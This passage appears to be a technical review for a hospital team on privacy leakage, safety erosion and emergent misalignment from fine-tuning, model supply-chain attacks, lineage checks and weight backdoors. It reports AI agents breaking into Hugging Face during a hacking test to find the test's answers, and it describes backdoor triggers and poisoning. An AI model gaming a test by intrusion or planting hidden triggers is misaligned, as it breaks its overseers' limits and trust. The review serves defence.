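Mireshghallah, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks*, showed that the earlier attacks had been too weak. Those attacks assumed that a note was in the training data if the model found its blanks easy to fill. But a routine sentence is easy for any model, and a strange one stays hard even after training. Mireshghallah and colleagues therefore compared the hospital's model $\theta$ with a reference model $\theta_R$ that had read medical articles but not the notes:

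$$L(s) = E(s;\theta) - E(s;\theta_R)$$

$E$ is the cost of filling blanks in the text $s$, averaged over random choices of blanks. If a sentence costs 1.6 under the hospital's model and 3.0 under the reference model, $L$ is −1.4, and the attacker concludes that the hospital's model has seen it before. They tried this on Lehman and colleagues' own models:

| | Hospital's model only | With a reference model |
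|---|---|---|
| AUC for a single passage | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Training passages found, at a 10% false positive rate | 15.6% | 79.2% |
| AUC using all of a patient's notes | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Replacing the medical reference model with ordinary BERT, which anyone can download, lowered the 0.90 only to 0.88.

This doesn't overturn Lehman and colleagues' result, because the attacker needs to have the text already and learns only that it was in the training data. That can still be harmful. If a clinic trained its model only on notes from patients with HIV, an attacker who learns that someone's notes were in the training data also learns that the person has HIV.

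All these models learned by filling blanks in the notes. A classifier fine-tuned on labels gets less practice at reproducing text, and there is less evidence about how much it leaks. In *Shareable artificial intelligence to extract cancer outcomes from electronic health records*, researchers attacked a classifier of oncologists' notes that they had deliberately overtrained. The attack distinguished notes used in training from other notes with an AUC of 0.71 (95% confidence interval 0.59 to 0.82). This classifier is closer to the forum team's situation, though the overtraining makes it more of a bad case than a typical one. The researchers suggest releasing a "student" model that learns from the first classifier's output on notes from another source. The attack on the student did no better than chance, but the student had also failed to learn the task, so the result is weak evidence that this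 approach prevents leaks.

### Generative models that reproduce records

A generative model can reproduce text it has memorised. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, fine-tuned the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 chat model to diagnose patients from 10,000 real inpatient records, which they deliberately did not de-identify. Diagnostic accuracy rose from 48.6% to 54.8%. When they prompted the model with the start of each record, it reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected health information, including 2,212 dates or ages and 901 names.

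They also measured how often the model reproduced at least 30 tokens in a row. When prompted with the first 500 tokens of a record, it did so 28.2% of the time. The original Llama 3, which had not been trained on these records, scored 7.2% on the same test, presumably because clinical notes are full of stock phrases. So perhaps a quarter of the 28.2% isn't memorisation. In a related model, memorisation climbed sharply by the third or fourth pass through the data, while accuracy kept improving until the seventh, so a team can't avoid the problem just by stopping training when accuracy peaks.

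An attacker is unlikely to have the first page of a stranger's medical record. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, tested what someone could learn with more ordinary information. They continued pretraining a Qwen model with nine billion weights on 378,035 identifiable notes from family doctors, then asked it to write notes about particular patients. The table gives AUCs for recovering a diagnosis:

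| What the attacker knows | Average of six diagnoses | Abortion | HIV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, marital status, job, number of children | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| The same, plus name | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| The same, plus name and some medications | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Name, date of birth, and the date, doctor and place of the last appointment | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.82 |

The last row covers the kind of information in an appointment reminder, which a relative or a billing clerk might know. To check that the model wasn't just guessing from a patient's age and sex, Ronaghi and colleagues repeated the test on similar patients whose notes had not been in the training data. With only public facts, the results were the same for both groups. With appointment details, the average AUC was 0.22 higher for patients in the training data.

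These figures need adjustment before anyone applies them to a real hospital. They cover only the generated notes that mention the diagnosis, which for HIV and abortion was about a third. About half of the test patients had the diagnosis in question. When the model indicated that a patient had had an abortion, it was right 98% of the time, but only about 8% of patients in the training data had had one. At that rate, the same model would be right about 80% of the time, which is still alarming. Counting all copied text also exaggerates the harm to patients, because 36% of the copied tokens were template text such as section headings.

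Removing names and dates before training should help, but it doesn't remove all the risk. In 200 outputs checked by hand, Li and colleagues found 30 identifying details that their automatic detection tool had missed, and 98 other sensitive details, such as drug use, that fall outside the standard definition. Differentially private training mathematically guarantees a limit on how much any single record can influence the weights. Jagannatha and colleagues report that clinical models trained this way leaked little and still improved on clinical text. For the forum team, the simplest protection is to keep the weights in the hospital, and a classifier that returns only a label can't reproduce the text of anyone's record.

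### Refusals that weaken after harmless training

Developers train chat models to decline requests for help with things like fraud or malware. The first clear demonstration that harmless fine-tuning can undo some of this training seems to have come from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca and Dolly, which are ordinary collections of instructions and helpful answers, with just one pass through the data. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests from 11 categories that Meta's or OpenAI's policies prohibited. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 (harmless) to 5, and the table shows the share that got a 5:

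| Model and dataset | Before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B), Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 (7B), Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |

The models still didn't give the worst kind of answer to most of the requests, but they gave it far more often than before. For Llama 2, Qi and colleagues used Meta's recommended settings. Training in larger steps or smaller batches generally did more damage.

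They suggest two possible causes. The model may forget its safety training, as networks often forget old tasks when they learn new ones. Or the new examples, in which the assistant always helps, may teach it to put helpfulness ahead of caution. A more recent study, *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), gives some reason to doubt that ordinary forgetting is the full explanation. Researchers fine-tuned models on just 100 harmless examples from Alpaca. Two versions of Llama 3 that had answered none of the harmful test requests beforehand then answered 60% and 86% of them. The training did much less damage to what the models had learned about science questions and news. The researchers think refusals depend on a fragile mechanism near the model's output that directs harmful requests towards a refusal.

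A safety score from a single run is also only approximate. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes repeating each fine-tuning run with five seeds. Harmfulness rose substantially every time, but the size of the increase varied. In the most variable case, a Llama model with a billion weights scored from 0.73 to 0.82, depending on the seed. If a team compares two training recipes with one run each, a difference of a few points may come from the seeds rather than the recipes.

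How much this matters to the hospital depends on what it uses the model for. If a chat model only labels comments as abusive or acceptable, weaker refusals will rarely matter. If it drafts replies to patients, it could give someone in crisis information that the original model would have withheld.

### Models fine-tuned for medicine

The evidence so far doesn't support assuming that a medical model is safer than the general model it came from. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares medical models with their general counterparts as controllers for a care robot and finds no significant safety benefit overall. UltraMedical was consistently safer than its original, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. For MedGemma, the result depended on the model's size. The researchers' explanation is that medical fine-tuning mostly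 rewards answering clinical questions, which may weaken a model's tendency to refuse. UltraMedical's result suggests that this isn't inevitable.

Fine-tuning can also damage qualities other than refusal. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compared Qwen3-8B with a version that differed only in its medical fine-tuning. The medical version handled contradictory information worse, and changing a patient's demographic details affected its answers more. The researchers suspect that medical text concentrates the demographic skews in clinical records. The comparison covered only one pair of models, so it shows that medical fine-tuning can do harm, but not how often it does.

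### Emergent misalignment

In the cases so far, fine-tuning made a model more willing to do what a user asked. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported a more surprising effect, which they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that they fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code.

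A control experiment used nearly identical flawed code but presented it as material for a security course, and most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared. The code itself therefore can't be the cause. The two datasets differed in apparent intent. In the original, an assistant gives people dangerous code without telling them, while in the control it gives them what they asked for.

*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports that other researchers have since found the effect with other training data, including bad medical advice. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training a Llama model with 70 billion weights on risky financial data raised the share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. The type of misbehaviour varies with the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites research in which models trained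 on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice gave directly harmful recommendations.

There are three main explanations:

- **A ready-made character.** Pretraining text contains plenty of malicious people, so the model may already have an internal representation of such a character, which the narrow training strengthens. The persona study tested this directly. Its researchers found a few directions in the original model's internal values that were common to four unrelated kinds of harmful training data. When they subtracted those directions throughout fine-tuning, the misalignment rate fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to a model that had never been fine-tuned produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.
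- **An easier solution.** A model could learn "write insecure code, but otherwise behave well", or it could learn "behave badly". Research summarised in *Follow the Gradient* (2026) indicates that the broad solution is more stable and reaches a lower loss, so training tends to find it.
- **Overlapping features.** Networks seem to store more concepts than they have separate directions for, so the concepts overlap. Strengthening one may strengthen its neighbours too.

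The first two explanations are compatible, since one describes what changes inside the model and the other why training would change it. The persona study's interventions are the strongest evidence, because they changed the supposed cause and the behaviour changed too. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* notes that researchers have tested the competing explanations on different models, data and training methods, so nobody can yet compare them properly.

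A hospital is unlikely to train a model on thousands of examples of deliberately bad advice. Some researchers also argue that training on only narrow, harmful data is unrealistic, and that developers would normally mix in ordinary examples. It isn't clear how much honest error, such as outdated dosing advice in old messages, would cause the effect. The security course result is somewhat reassuring because it suggests that the apparent intent matters more than the flaws.

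### How well the repairs work

Researchers have tried to prevent or reverse the damage in several ways. The rates in this table come from different tests, so they are comparable within a row but not between rows:

| Repair | Original model | After fine-tuning | With the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing 500 safety examples into Alpaca (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 5.5% | 31.8% | 19.7% |
| Steering the model's internal values towards honesty (Llama 3.3 70B) | 0.0% | 40.7% | 20.8–24.2% |
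| Subtracting the persona directions during fine-tuning | not given | 27.7% | 0.0% |

The simplest option is to mix in safety examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals. This needs no special access to the model. Qi and colleagues found that it helped but didn't fully restore the model's original safety. Using more examples didn't clearly work better, and with 1,000 the rate of harmful responses was 22.1%.

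Steering adds a chosen vector to the model's internal activations each time the model runs. In the financial experiment, it cut misaligned answers by less than half in one version and by about half in the other. It improved honesty more, raising the model's score on a separate test from 46.2% to between 74.6% and 79.4%. The original model scored 56.3%.

Subtracting the persona directions worked best, but it requires finding those directions first and changing the training code to remove them at every step, which is demanding work for a hospital's software team. The method also targets emergent misalignment specifically, so it might not stop fine-tuning on harmless data like Alpaca from weakening refusals.

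Training a damaged model again on good examples can hide the damage without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. After training on all 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test. But when the researchers added instructions about coding to the prompt, it still misbehaved substantially on two of the eight test questions. They found the same pattern in DeepSeek-V3.1. The remaining problem resembled a planted trigger, although it was unintentional. A team that fine-tunes a chat model on patient messages should therefore test it with prompts that look like patient messages, because a general safety test could miss behaviour that the fine-tuning data caused.

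## How can an organisation tell whether downloaded weights are what they claim to be?

The hospital team has only a name on a web page and a file of numbers that nobody can check by reading, whereas researchers who study fine-tuning usually know exactly which model they started from. The team needs to know whether the publisher is who the name suggests, whether the file is the one the publisher released, and whether the model descends from the parent listed on its page. These need separate checks because an intact file can come from an impostor, and an honest publisher can list the wrong parent.

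### Account names that change hands

Every Hugging Face model published under an account has a two-part name, such as FacebookAI/roberta-base, and many programs fetch models by that name alone. The first part is the account name, which is weak evidence of who runs the account. Hugging Face's own staff, for example, run the FacebookAI page. In 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that anyone could register an account name after its owner had deleted it. Unit 42 called the resulting attack "model namespace reuse".

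Unit 42 illustrates the attack with an invented company, DentalAI, which publishes a model called toothfAIry that finds cavities in dental images:

1. A developer writes the name DentalAI/toothfAIry into a medical program.
2. DentalAI deletes its account, and the program can no longer download the model.
3. A stranger registers the name DentalAI and uploads a different model called toothfAIry.
4. The developer's program starts working again, with the stranger's files.

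The failed downloads in step 2 give the developer some warning, but the developer gets none if another company buys DentalAI and moves the models to its own account first. Hugging Face then redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so the program keeps working after DentalAI deletes its account. When the stranger registers the old name, the redirect stops and the program fetches the stranger's model instead.

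The attack also worked through large companies' catalogues, so customers could have installed a stranger's model without visiting Hugging Face. Google's Vertex AI lets customers deploy many Hugging Face models in a few steps, and a green tick marks those that Google has verified will deploy. Unit 42 found several ticked models whose authors' accounts no longer existed. The researchers registered one of the abandoned names, uploaded a model containing hidden code and deployed it through Vertex AI, which gave them access to the container running the model. They did the same in Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry and gained a foothold in the customer's Azure environment.

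Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and also told Microsoft and Hugging Face. Google now scans its catalogue every day for models whose authors have disappeared and blocks their deployment. A daily scan might still miss a name that someone registers within hours of its deletion. Unit 42 considers the underlying problem unsolved for anyone who fetches models by name alone. It found thousands of open-source projects that refer to models with reusable names, including some popular ones. Unit 42's own demonstrations and searches show that the attack works, but not how often criminals use it.

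Unit 42 recommends keeping a scanned copy of the model on the organisation's own storage, or at least specifying the exact version a program downloads. It also suggests searching all code for model names, because they can appear in default settings, comments and example notebooks. For the forum team, a local copy of RoBERTa is probably the easiest choice, since the model is small and the team doesn't need updates.

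### A fake OpenAI model

An impostor can also succeed with a new account name if people don't check it closely. In April 2026, OpenAI introduced Privacy Filter, which finds and removes personal details in text (The Hacker News, 2026). A hospital might want such a tool to strip names from patient notes before training a model on them.

On 7 May, a security company found a fake version of an OpenAI model on Hugging Face under the name Open-OSS/privacy-filter. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that its makers copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's real documentation, and added an instruction to run a script. The script displayed fake training output while it fetched a program that stole passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows computers. The function that started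 the theft was named as if it checked the file's integrity.

The fake reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks these numbers were "almost certainly" inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the model, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns that looked automatically generated. The number of people who ran the script is unknown and could be far smaller than the download count.

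Hugging Face removed the fake after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer also found six other repositories, all from one account, with nearly the same malicious script. Some had names suggesting they contained versions of well-known Qwen and DeepSeek models.

A page's popularity therefore doesn't show that it is safe. The model card was no help either, because anyone can copy one. A user could have spotted the fake from its account name, Open-OSS, or avoided it by following a link from OpenAI's website.

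### Weight files that can run code

In the Privacy Filter case, the malicious code was in a script beside the model. A weight file can also contain such code if it uses pickle, a general format for saving Python objects. Developers long used pickle for model weights.

A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding saved objects, which can include calling a function with given arguments. In a legitimate weight file, that function might build a table of numbers. An attacker can name a different function, such as one that runs a command on the computer. Python follows the instructions as it loads the file, so the command runs before anyone can test the model. Since 2025, PyTorch, which most people use to load such files, has by default restricted which functions the files can call, but older versions and other loaders may not.

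A safetensors file has no instructions to follow. It begins with the length of its header, then the header, which lists each table's name, number type, dimensions and position in the file. The rest is raw numbers. For RoBERTa's embedding table, the header gives 50,265 rows and 768 columns. At four bytes per number, the loader knows to read

$$50{,}265 \times 768 \times 4 = 154{,}414{,}080 \text{ bytes}$$

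and put them in a table. If an attacker hides a command among those bytes, the loader treats it as more numbers. A bug in the loader could still create an opening, but the format itself offers no way to call a function.

Many repositories offer the same weights in both pickle and safetensors formats. Setting `use_safetensors=True` in Hugging Face's library prevents it from loading the pickle version. Some models also need custom Python code from their repository, which the library runs only if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. The library already includes the code for RoBERTa, so a supposed copy of RoBERTa that requires this setting is suspect.

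### Pinned commits, hashes and signatures

Once the team has decided whom to trust, it can check that it keeps getting the same file. Hugging Face stores models in Git, a system that records each saved version as a commit. Git calculates each commit's identifier from the commit's contents, which for a large weight file include a short record with the file's hash.

The team pins a commit by putting the commit's full identifier in the `revision` setting of its download code. If DentalAI's customers had done this, their programs would have requested a commit that the stranger's repository didn't have, and the download would have failed. Setting `revision` to "main" doesn't pin anything, because "main" always refers to the latest version. Pinning relies on Hugging Face to deliver the right files for the identifier, so it may not help if someone has broken into Hugging Face.

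A hash is a short fingerprint that the team can calculate on its own computer. SHA-256, the usual method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, normally written as 64 characters. Changing one weight in RoBERTa produces a completely different result. The chance that two unrelated files share a hash by accident is about

$$2^{-256} \approx 10^{-77}$$

and nobody has published a practical way to make a second file match on purpose.

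A matching hash doesn't rule out tampering if the hash came from the same page as the file, because an attacker who controls that page can replace both. The team needs a hash from somewhere else, such as the publisher's own website or a record the team made when it tested the model. A mismatch doesn't prove tampering, because saving the same weights in another format also changes the hash.

A digital signature ties the file to its publisher. The publisher calculates the file's hash and signs it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the result. This works only if the publisher has kept the private key secret and the team knows that the public key belongs to the publisher.

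| Check | What a pass shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned commit | Hugging Face has delivered the version the team chose | The team chose a bad version, or someone has compromised the site |
| Hash | The file is identical to the one whose hash the team has | The hash came from an impostor |
| Signature | Someone with the private key signed this exact file | The key was stolen or belongs to an impostor |

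None of these checks shows that a model behaves well. A team that had pinned the fake Privacy Filter would have downloaded the same malware every time, with a matching hash. A biased model from a careless publisher can still have a valid signature.

The hospital can use hashes for its own files too. If it records the hash of the classifier it tested and checks the file against that hash each time the forum software starts, it will detect a swapped file unless the attacker can also change the recorded hash.

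### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, an intruder got into part of Hugging Face's internal systems. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system of unknown origin. By then, the company had found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models, datasets or apps, and it had verified that its published software was clean. It was still assessing whether the intruder had reached customer data.

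Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible. It had been testing their hacking abilities, and they had broken into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. This makes it less likely that they deliberately changed a model like RoBERTa, since doing so wouldn't have helped them find those answers.

Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. In a summary quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company reports that the only customer content accessed was five datasets that seemed connected to the test, and that no other customer-facing models or datasets were affected.

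The available evidence suggests that the agents didn't alter any models, but it comes mainly from Hugging Face, the company they broke into. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that the agents obtained write permissions, so Hugging Face's conclusion that they made no changes depends on the records it examined. Those permissions may not have covered hosted models.

An organisation that saved a copy of RoBERTa, or just its hash, before July can download the same version again and compare the two instead of relying on Hugging Face's investigation. A match would show that this file hadn't changed.

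### Testing whether one model descends from another

Hashes are no use for checking ancestry. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so the new file's hash has nothing in common with its parent's.

*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) points out that publishers don't have to name a model's parent on its Hugging Face page, and that nobody verifies the entry if they do. It can be wrong by mistake, or because a third party re-uploaded the model without the original details. The parent matters because its licence may cover the new model, and the new model can inherit its weaknesses. The paper cites research in which attack prompts designed for a pretrained model worked better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts designed for unrelated models. An organisation also needs to know the parent to ask about pretraining data or to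 apply a policy on models from particular countries.

Nikolic and colleagues introduced a statistical test for ancestry in 2025. It compares the next token that each model predicts after the same $N$ unfinished texts. For a suspected parent $f$ and a model $g$, the agreement rate is

$$a(f,g) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[f(x_t) = g(x_t)]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the predictions match and 0 if they don't. The rate means little by itself, because any two competent models will continue "The capital of France is" in the same way. The test therefore also measures how often $g$ agrees with control models that are known to be unrelated.

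Suppose a model agrees with its supposed parent on 620 of 1,000 texts, and with ten unrelated models on 380 to 430. The gap between the parent and the closest unrelated model is 0.19. If we treat the two rates as independent, the standard error of that gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{1000} + \frac{0.43 \times 0.57}{1000}} \approx 0.022$$

The gap is almost nine standard errors, so luck in the choice of texts can't explain it. If the model had agreed with its supposed parent on only 440 texts, the gap would have been less than half a standard error, and the team would have had no real evidence of a relationship.

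Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, tried Nikolic and colleagues' test on 160 models and their base models. They report 99.32% precision and 91.25% recall, so the test found 146 of the 160 real relationships and raised one false alarm among 2,400 unrelated pairs. A positive result is therefore strong evidence of descent, but the test missed about one real descendant in eleven. The unrelated pairs appear to have been made by pairing each model with the base models of 15 other families, and close relatives would be harder to tell apart.

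### Choosing among many possible parents

An organisation may have a whole list of possible parents and no separate group of models that it knows to be unrelated. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, compare each candidate with the rest of the list:

1. They measure the distance between each candidate's response and the target model's response to every prompt. Let $\bar L_i$ be candidate $i$'s average distance and $\bar L$ the average for the whole list.
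2. They calculate how unusual each candidate is and note the lowest score:

$$t_i = \frac{\bar L_i - \bar L}{\sqrt{\widehat{\text{var}}(\bar L_i - \bar L)}}$$

3. They shuffle the distances among the candidates, separately for each prompt, and calculate the lowest score again. They do this 1,000 times to see what scores would arise if no candidate were special.
4. If no more than 5% of the shuffles give a score as low as the real one, they move the closest candidate to a list of probable ancestors and repeat the process with the others. Otherwise they stop.

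Qiu and colleagues tested this on models with up to three billion weights from Hugging Face. When two of 50 candidates were true ancestors, the method found both 96% of the time. Its lists contained 2.1 models on average, so it rarely included an unrelated one.

However, these unrelated models were chosen at random. A significant result in step 4 shows only that some candidates are closer to the target than others. If the real parent isn't on the list, the method could pick a more distant relative or a model trained on similar text.

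In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) show that similar training text seriously complicates checks of a model's identity. They gave 32 open-weight models 250 fixed prompts and recorded the 20 tokens each model ranked highest shortly before its final layer. They scored each pair of models by dividing the number of tokens on both lists by the number on at least one. A score of 0.22 means the models share about 7 of their 20 tokens, and 0.48 means about 13. They also calculated a corrected score, which subtracts the overlap that remains when the two models answer different prompts.

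| Relationship | Score | Corrected score | Pairs compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same training data, separate weights | 0.48 | 0.35 | 3 |
| Model and the base it was fine-tuned from | 0.39 | 0.33 | 3 |
| Two sizes of model from one family | 0.38 | 0.28 | 36 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 0.37 | 0.25 | 30 |
| No known link | 0.22 | 0.17 | 418 |

Models that shared training data but no weights looked slightly more alike than parents and children did. This may be partly because all three children had been trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, which probably changed them more than ordinary fine-tuning would. The base and instruction-tuned versions of one Qwen model scored 0.81. But the effect of shared data seems real, because it also appeared in models from different organisations with different designs. BERT and RoBERTa both trained on Wikipedia and BookCorpus,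 so a similar test for encoders might find a resemblance between them even though neither descends from the other.

Wu and colleagues also tried to identify the parents of five DeepSeek-R1 models from 33 candidates. The true parent ranked first in one case and second in the other four, behind another model from the same developer. When they removed the true parent, a relative from the same developer ranked first every time. This kind of test can narrow down a model's family, but a high rank doesn't establish that a candidate is the parent.

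### Telling parent from child

Agreement is the same in both directions, $a(f,g) = a(g,f)$, so a test based on it can show that two models are related but not which came first. If someone uploads an old model and claims that another developer copied it, the agreement rate won't show whether the claim is true.

Li, Zeng and colleagues solve this by adding a third model from the same family, which they call a witness. If two people leave a crossroads and walk the same distance, one north and the other east, they are 90 degrees apart as seen from the crossroads. The northern walker sees the crossroads to the south and the other walker to the southeast, only 45 degrees apart. Fine-tuned models are like the walkers, because training usually moves each one away from the parent in a different direction.

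The method measures these angles between sets of weights. Let $\rho$ be the cosine of the angle between the two models' changes from the parent, and $\lambda$ the size of the child's change divided by the size of the witness's. Then the cosines seen from the parent and the child are

$$C_{\text{parent}} = \rho \qquad C_{\text{child}} = \frac{\lambda - \rho}{\sqrt{\lambda^2 + 1 - 2\lambda\rho}}$$

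If the child and the witness have changed by equal amounts in unrelated directions ($\lambda = 1$, $\rho = 0$), the parent's value is 0 and the child's is 0.71. The model with the lower value is probably the parent. If the child changed only a tenth as much as the witness, its value falls to 0.10, which is much harder to distinguish from the parent's. Testing a lightly fine-tuned classifier therefore requires a witness that was also lightly fine-tuned.

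This method identified the parent correctly in 95.3% of decisions when tested on 176 language models from 16 families. It was less accurate at distinguishing a parent and child from two siblings, scoring 82.4% when both kinds of pair count equally. It needs all three sets of weights and prior knowledge that the models are related. The accuracy figures also depend on the family relationships listed on Hugging Face, which are the unverified records that such a test is meant to check.

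Ogawa and colleagues have a method that works without the weights, as long as the verifier can see the probabilities a model gives to chosen answers. Fine-tuning on a task $\tau$ makes the task's training answers more probable, and later descendants inherit some of that increase. Let $\bar S_m(\tau)$ be the log-probability per token that model $m$ gives the task's answers, averaged over a set of examples. The difference between models $f$ and $m$ is then

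$$\delta_\tau(f \to m) = \bar S_m(\tau) - \bar S_f(\tau)$$

If the answers average −2.0 under $f$ and −1.2 under $m$, the average is 0.8 higher under $m$, which suggests that $m$ came later. The method combines such differences across several tasks to build a family tree.

It found the right parent 74% of the time when the verifier had the actual training examples. Guessing would be right about 17% of the time in the seven-model trees that made up most of the tests. The verifier must also know the original model and all the possible fine-tuning tasks, and no model in the tree can be missing. Those conditions are unrealistic for a stranger's model on Hugging Face, but they could hold if the hospital paid a company to fine-tune a named generative model on its 8,000 comments and wanted to check that the company had used that model.

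### Ancestry checks for encoders such as RoBERTa

The error rates above don't carry over to RoBERTa, because the methods of Nikolic, Qiu, Wu, Ogawa and their respective colleagues all use next-token predictions, which RoBERTa doesn't make. A fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier can usually no longer fill in blanks, because a classification head has replaced the part that did so. It returns only a few label probabilities, and two unrelated classifiers trained for the same job should agree on most of them.

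The witness method looks more promising because it needs only weights, and RoBERTa's many published fine-tuned versions could serve as witnesses. But Li, Zeng and colleagues tested its accuracy on generative language models, models that combine images with text, and image generators. Someone would need to measure its accuracy on encoders such as RoBERTa before a hospital relied on it.

The forum team can do a simpler check if it downloads a classifier whose page names RoBERTa as the parent. RoBERTa's embedding table has one row for each token in its vocabulary, and ordinary fine-tuning barely changes the rows for tokens that never appear in the new examples. Thousands of rows should therefore be almost identical to those in the original RoBERTa. If they are, the classifier's table almost certainly came from RoBERTa or one of its descendants, though someone could have copied the table into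 a different model, so the team should compare the other layers too. Large differences there would need an explanation, but they wouldn't rule out descent, because someone hiding a model's origin could reorder its internal units without changing what it does.

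## Can a hidden trigger planted in the weights survive fine-tuning?

A matching hash confirms that the hospital team has the file its publisher released, but the publisher, or someone who tampered with the training text, could still have hidden a backdoor in the weights before release. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Unlike the malicious code in the fake Privacy Filter, a backdoor runs no extra program. The harm comes from the label or text the model produces.

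Experiments since 2020 have shown that backdoors can survive fine-tuning, including in BERT, which has nearly the same design as RoBERTa. There is much less evidence that anyone has used one against a real organisation.

### A filter with one hidden exception

In the simple classifier with one weight per word, an abusive comment whose weights add up to 3 gets a score of $\sigma(3)$, or 95%, and the filter holds it back. If a rare token, "zqv", has a weight of −8, adding it to the same comment lowers the total to −5 and the score to 0.7%, so the filter lets the comment through. This weight doesn't change the score of any comment without "zqv".

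An ordinary accuracy test will almost certainly miss the backdoor. If the trigger "zqv" appears in one comment in a million, a test set of 2,000 comments has about a 0.2% chance of including it. Even then, the one mistake it caused would lower accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points.

Fine-tuning may not remove the trigger either. If none of the hospital's 8,000 comments contains "zqv", its weight will still be −8 afterwards, just as the weight of "gay" did not change in the earlier example.

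In RoBERTa, the rare token's own row in the embedding table barely moves either, but fine-tuning also changes the layers that all tokens share. Let $L_B$ be a loss that is low when the backdoor works, $L_T$ the loss on the hospital's task and $\eta$ the learning rate. One step of fine-tuning then changes the first loss by about

$$-\eta\, \nabla L_B \cdot \nabla L_T$$

If the two gradients are unrelated, their inner product is close to zero and the step barely affects the backdoor. If they point in opposing directions, $L_B$ rises and the backdoor weakens, and larger steps weaken it more.

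### Poisoned encoders in 2020

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, tested whether a hidden trigger in BERT could survive fine-tuning. They altered the pretrained weights, fine-tuned the model on clean examples as a victim would, and added rare triggers to test texts. The triggers were meant to make the model classify negative film reviews as positive and let toxic comments and spam past a filter. The table shows results for their strongest method when the attacker knew the victim's fine-tuning data. Scores on ordinary text are accuracy for reviews and, for the other tasks, a measure that balances misses and false alarms.

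| Task | Texts flipped, clean model | Texts flipped, poisoned model | Ordinary score, clean model | Ordinary score, poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 4.2% | 100% | 92.9 | 92.3 |
| Toxic comments | 7.3% | 100% | 80.2 | 79.3 |
| Spam | 0.4% | 57.8% | 99.0 | 98.8 |

A team that saw only the last column would have no reason to worry. The attack also worked when the attacker had only similar data from elsewhere, flipping the classification of at least 96.7% of the toxic comments. For spam, that version lowered the ordinary score to 68.8, which a victim would notice. Kurita and colleagues think spam was harder because spam emails contain so many other obvious signs.

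Raising the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 cut the flip rate for film reviews from 100% to 65% and lowered accuracy by about two points. This defence is unreliable, because with the higher rate and smaller batches, the poisoned toxicity filter still let through 82% to 100% of the toxic comments, depending on what the attacker knew. Liu and colleagues' usual rates for RoBERTa are close to the lower rate, at which the backdoors survived.

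The proposed defence is to add each word in the vocabulary to a sample of texts and look for rare words that flip an unusual number of labels. For RoBERTa, trying all 50,265 tokens on 100 abusive comments would take about five million classifications, or roughly $170 at the $33 per million texts in Valdes Gonzalez's comparison. Trying every ordered pair of tokens would cost over $8 million, so exhaustive search is practical only for single tokens. The triggers stood out clearly in the film review and toxicity models but less so in the spam model, where the backdoor was weaker.

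### Poisoned training text

An attacker who can't change a model's weights directly may still be able to influence its training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker must control a certain share of that text, which would make large models hard to poison. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the text (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*).

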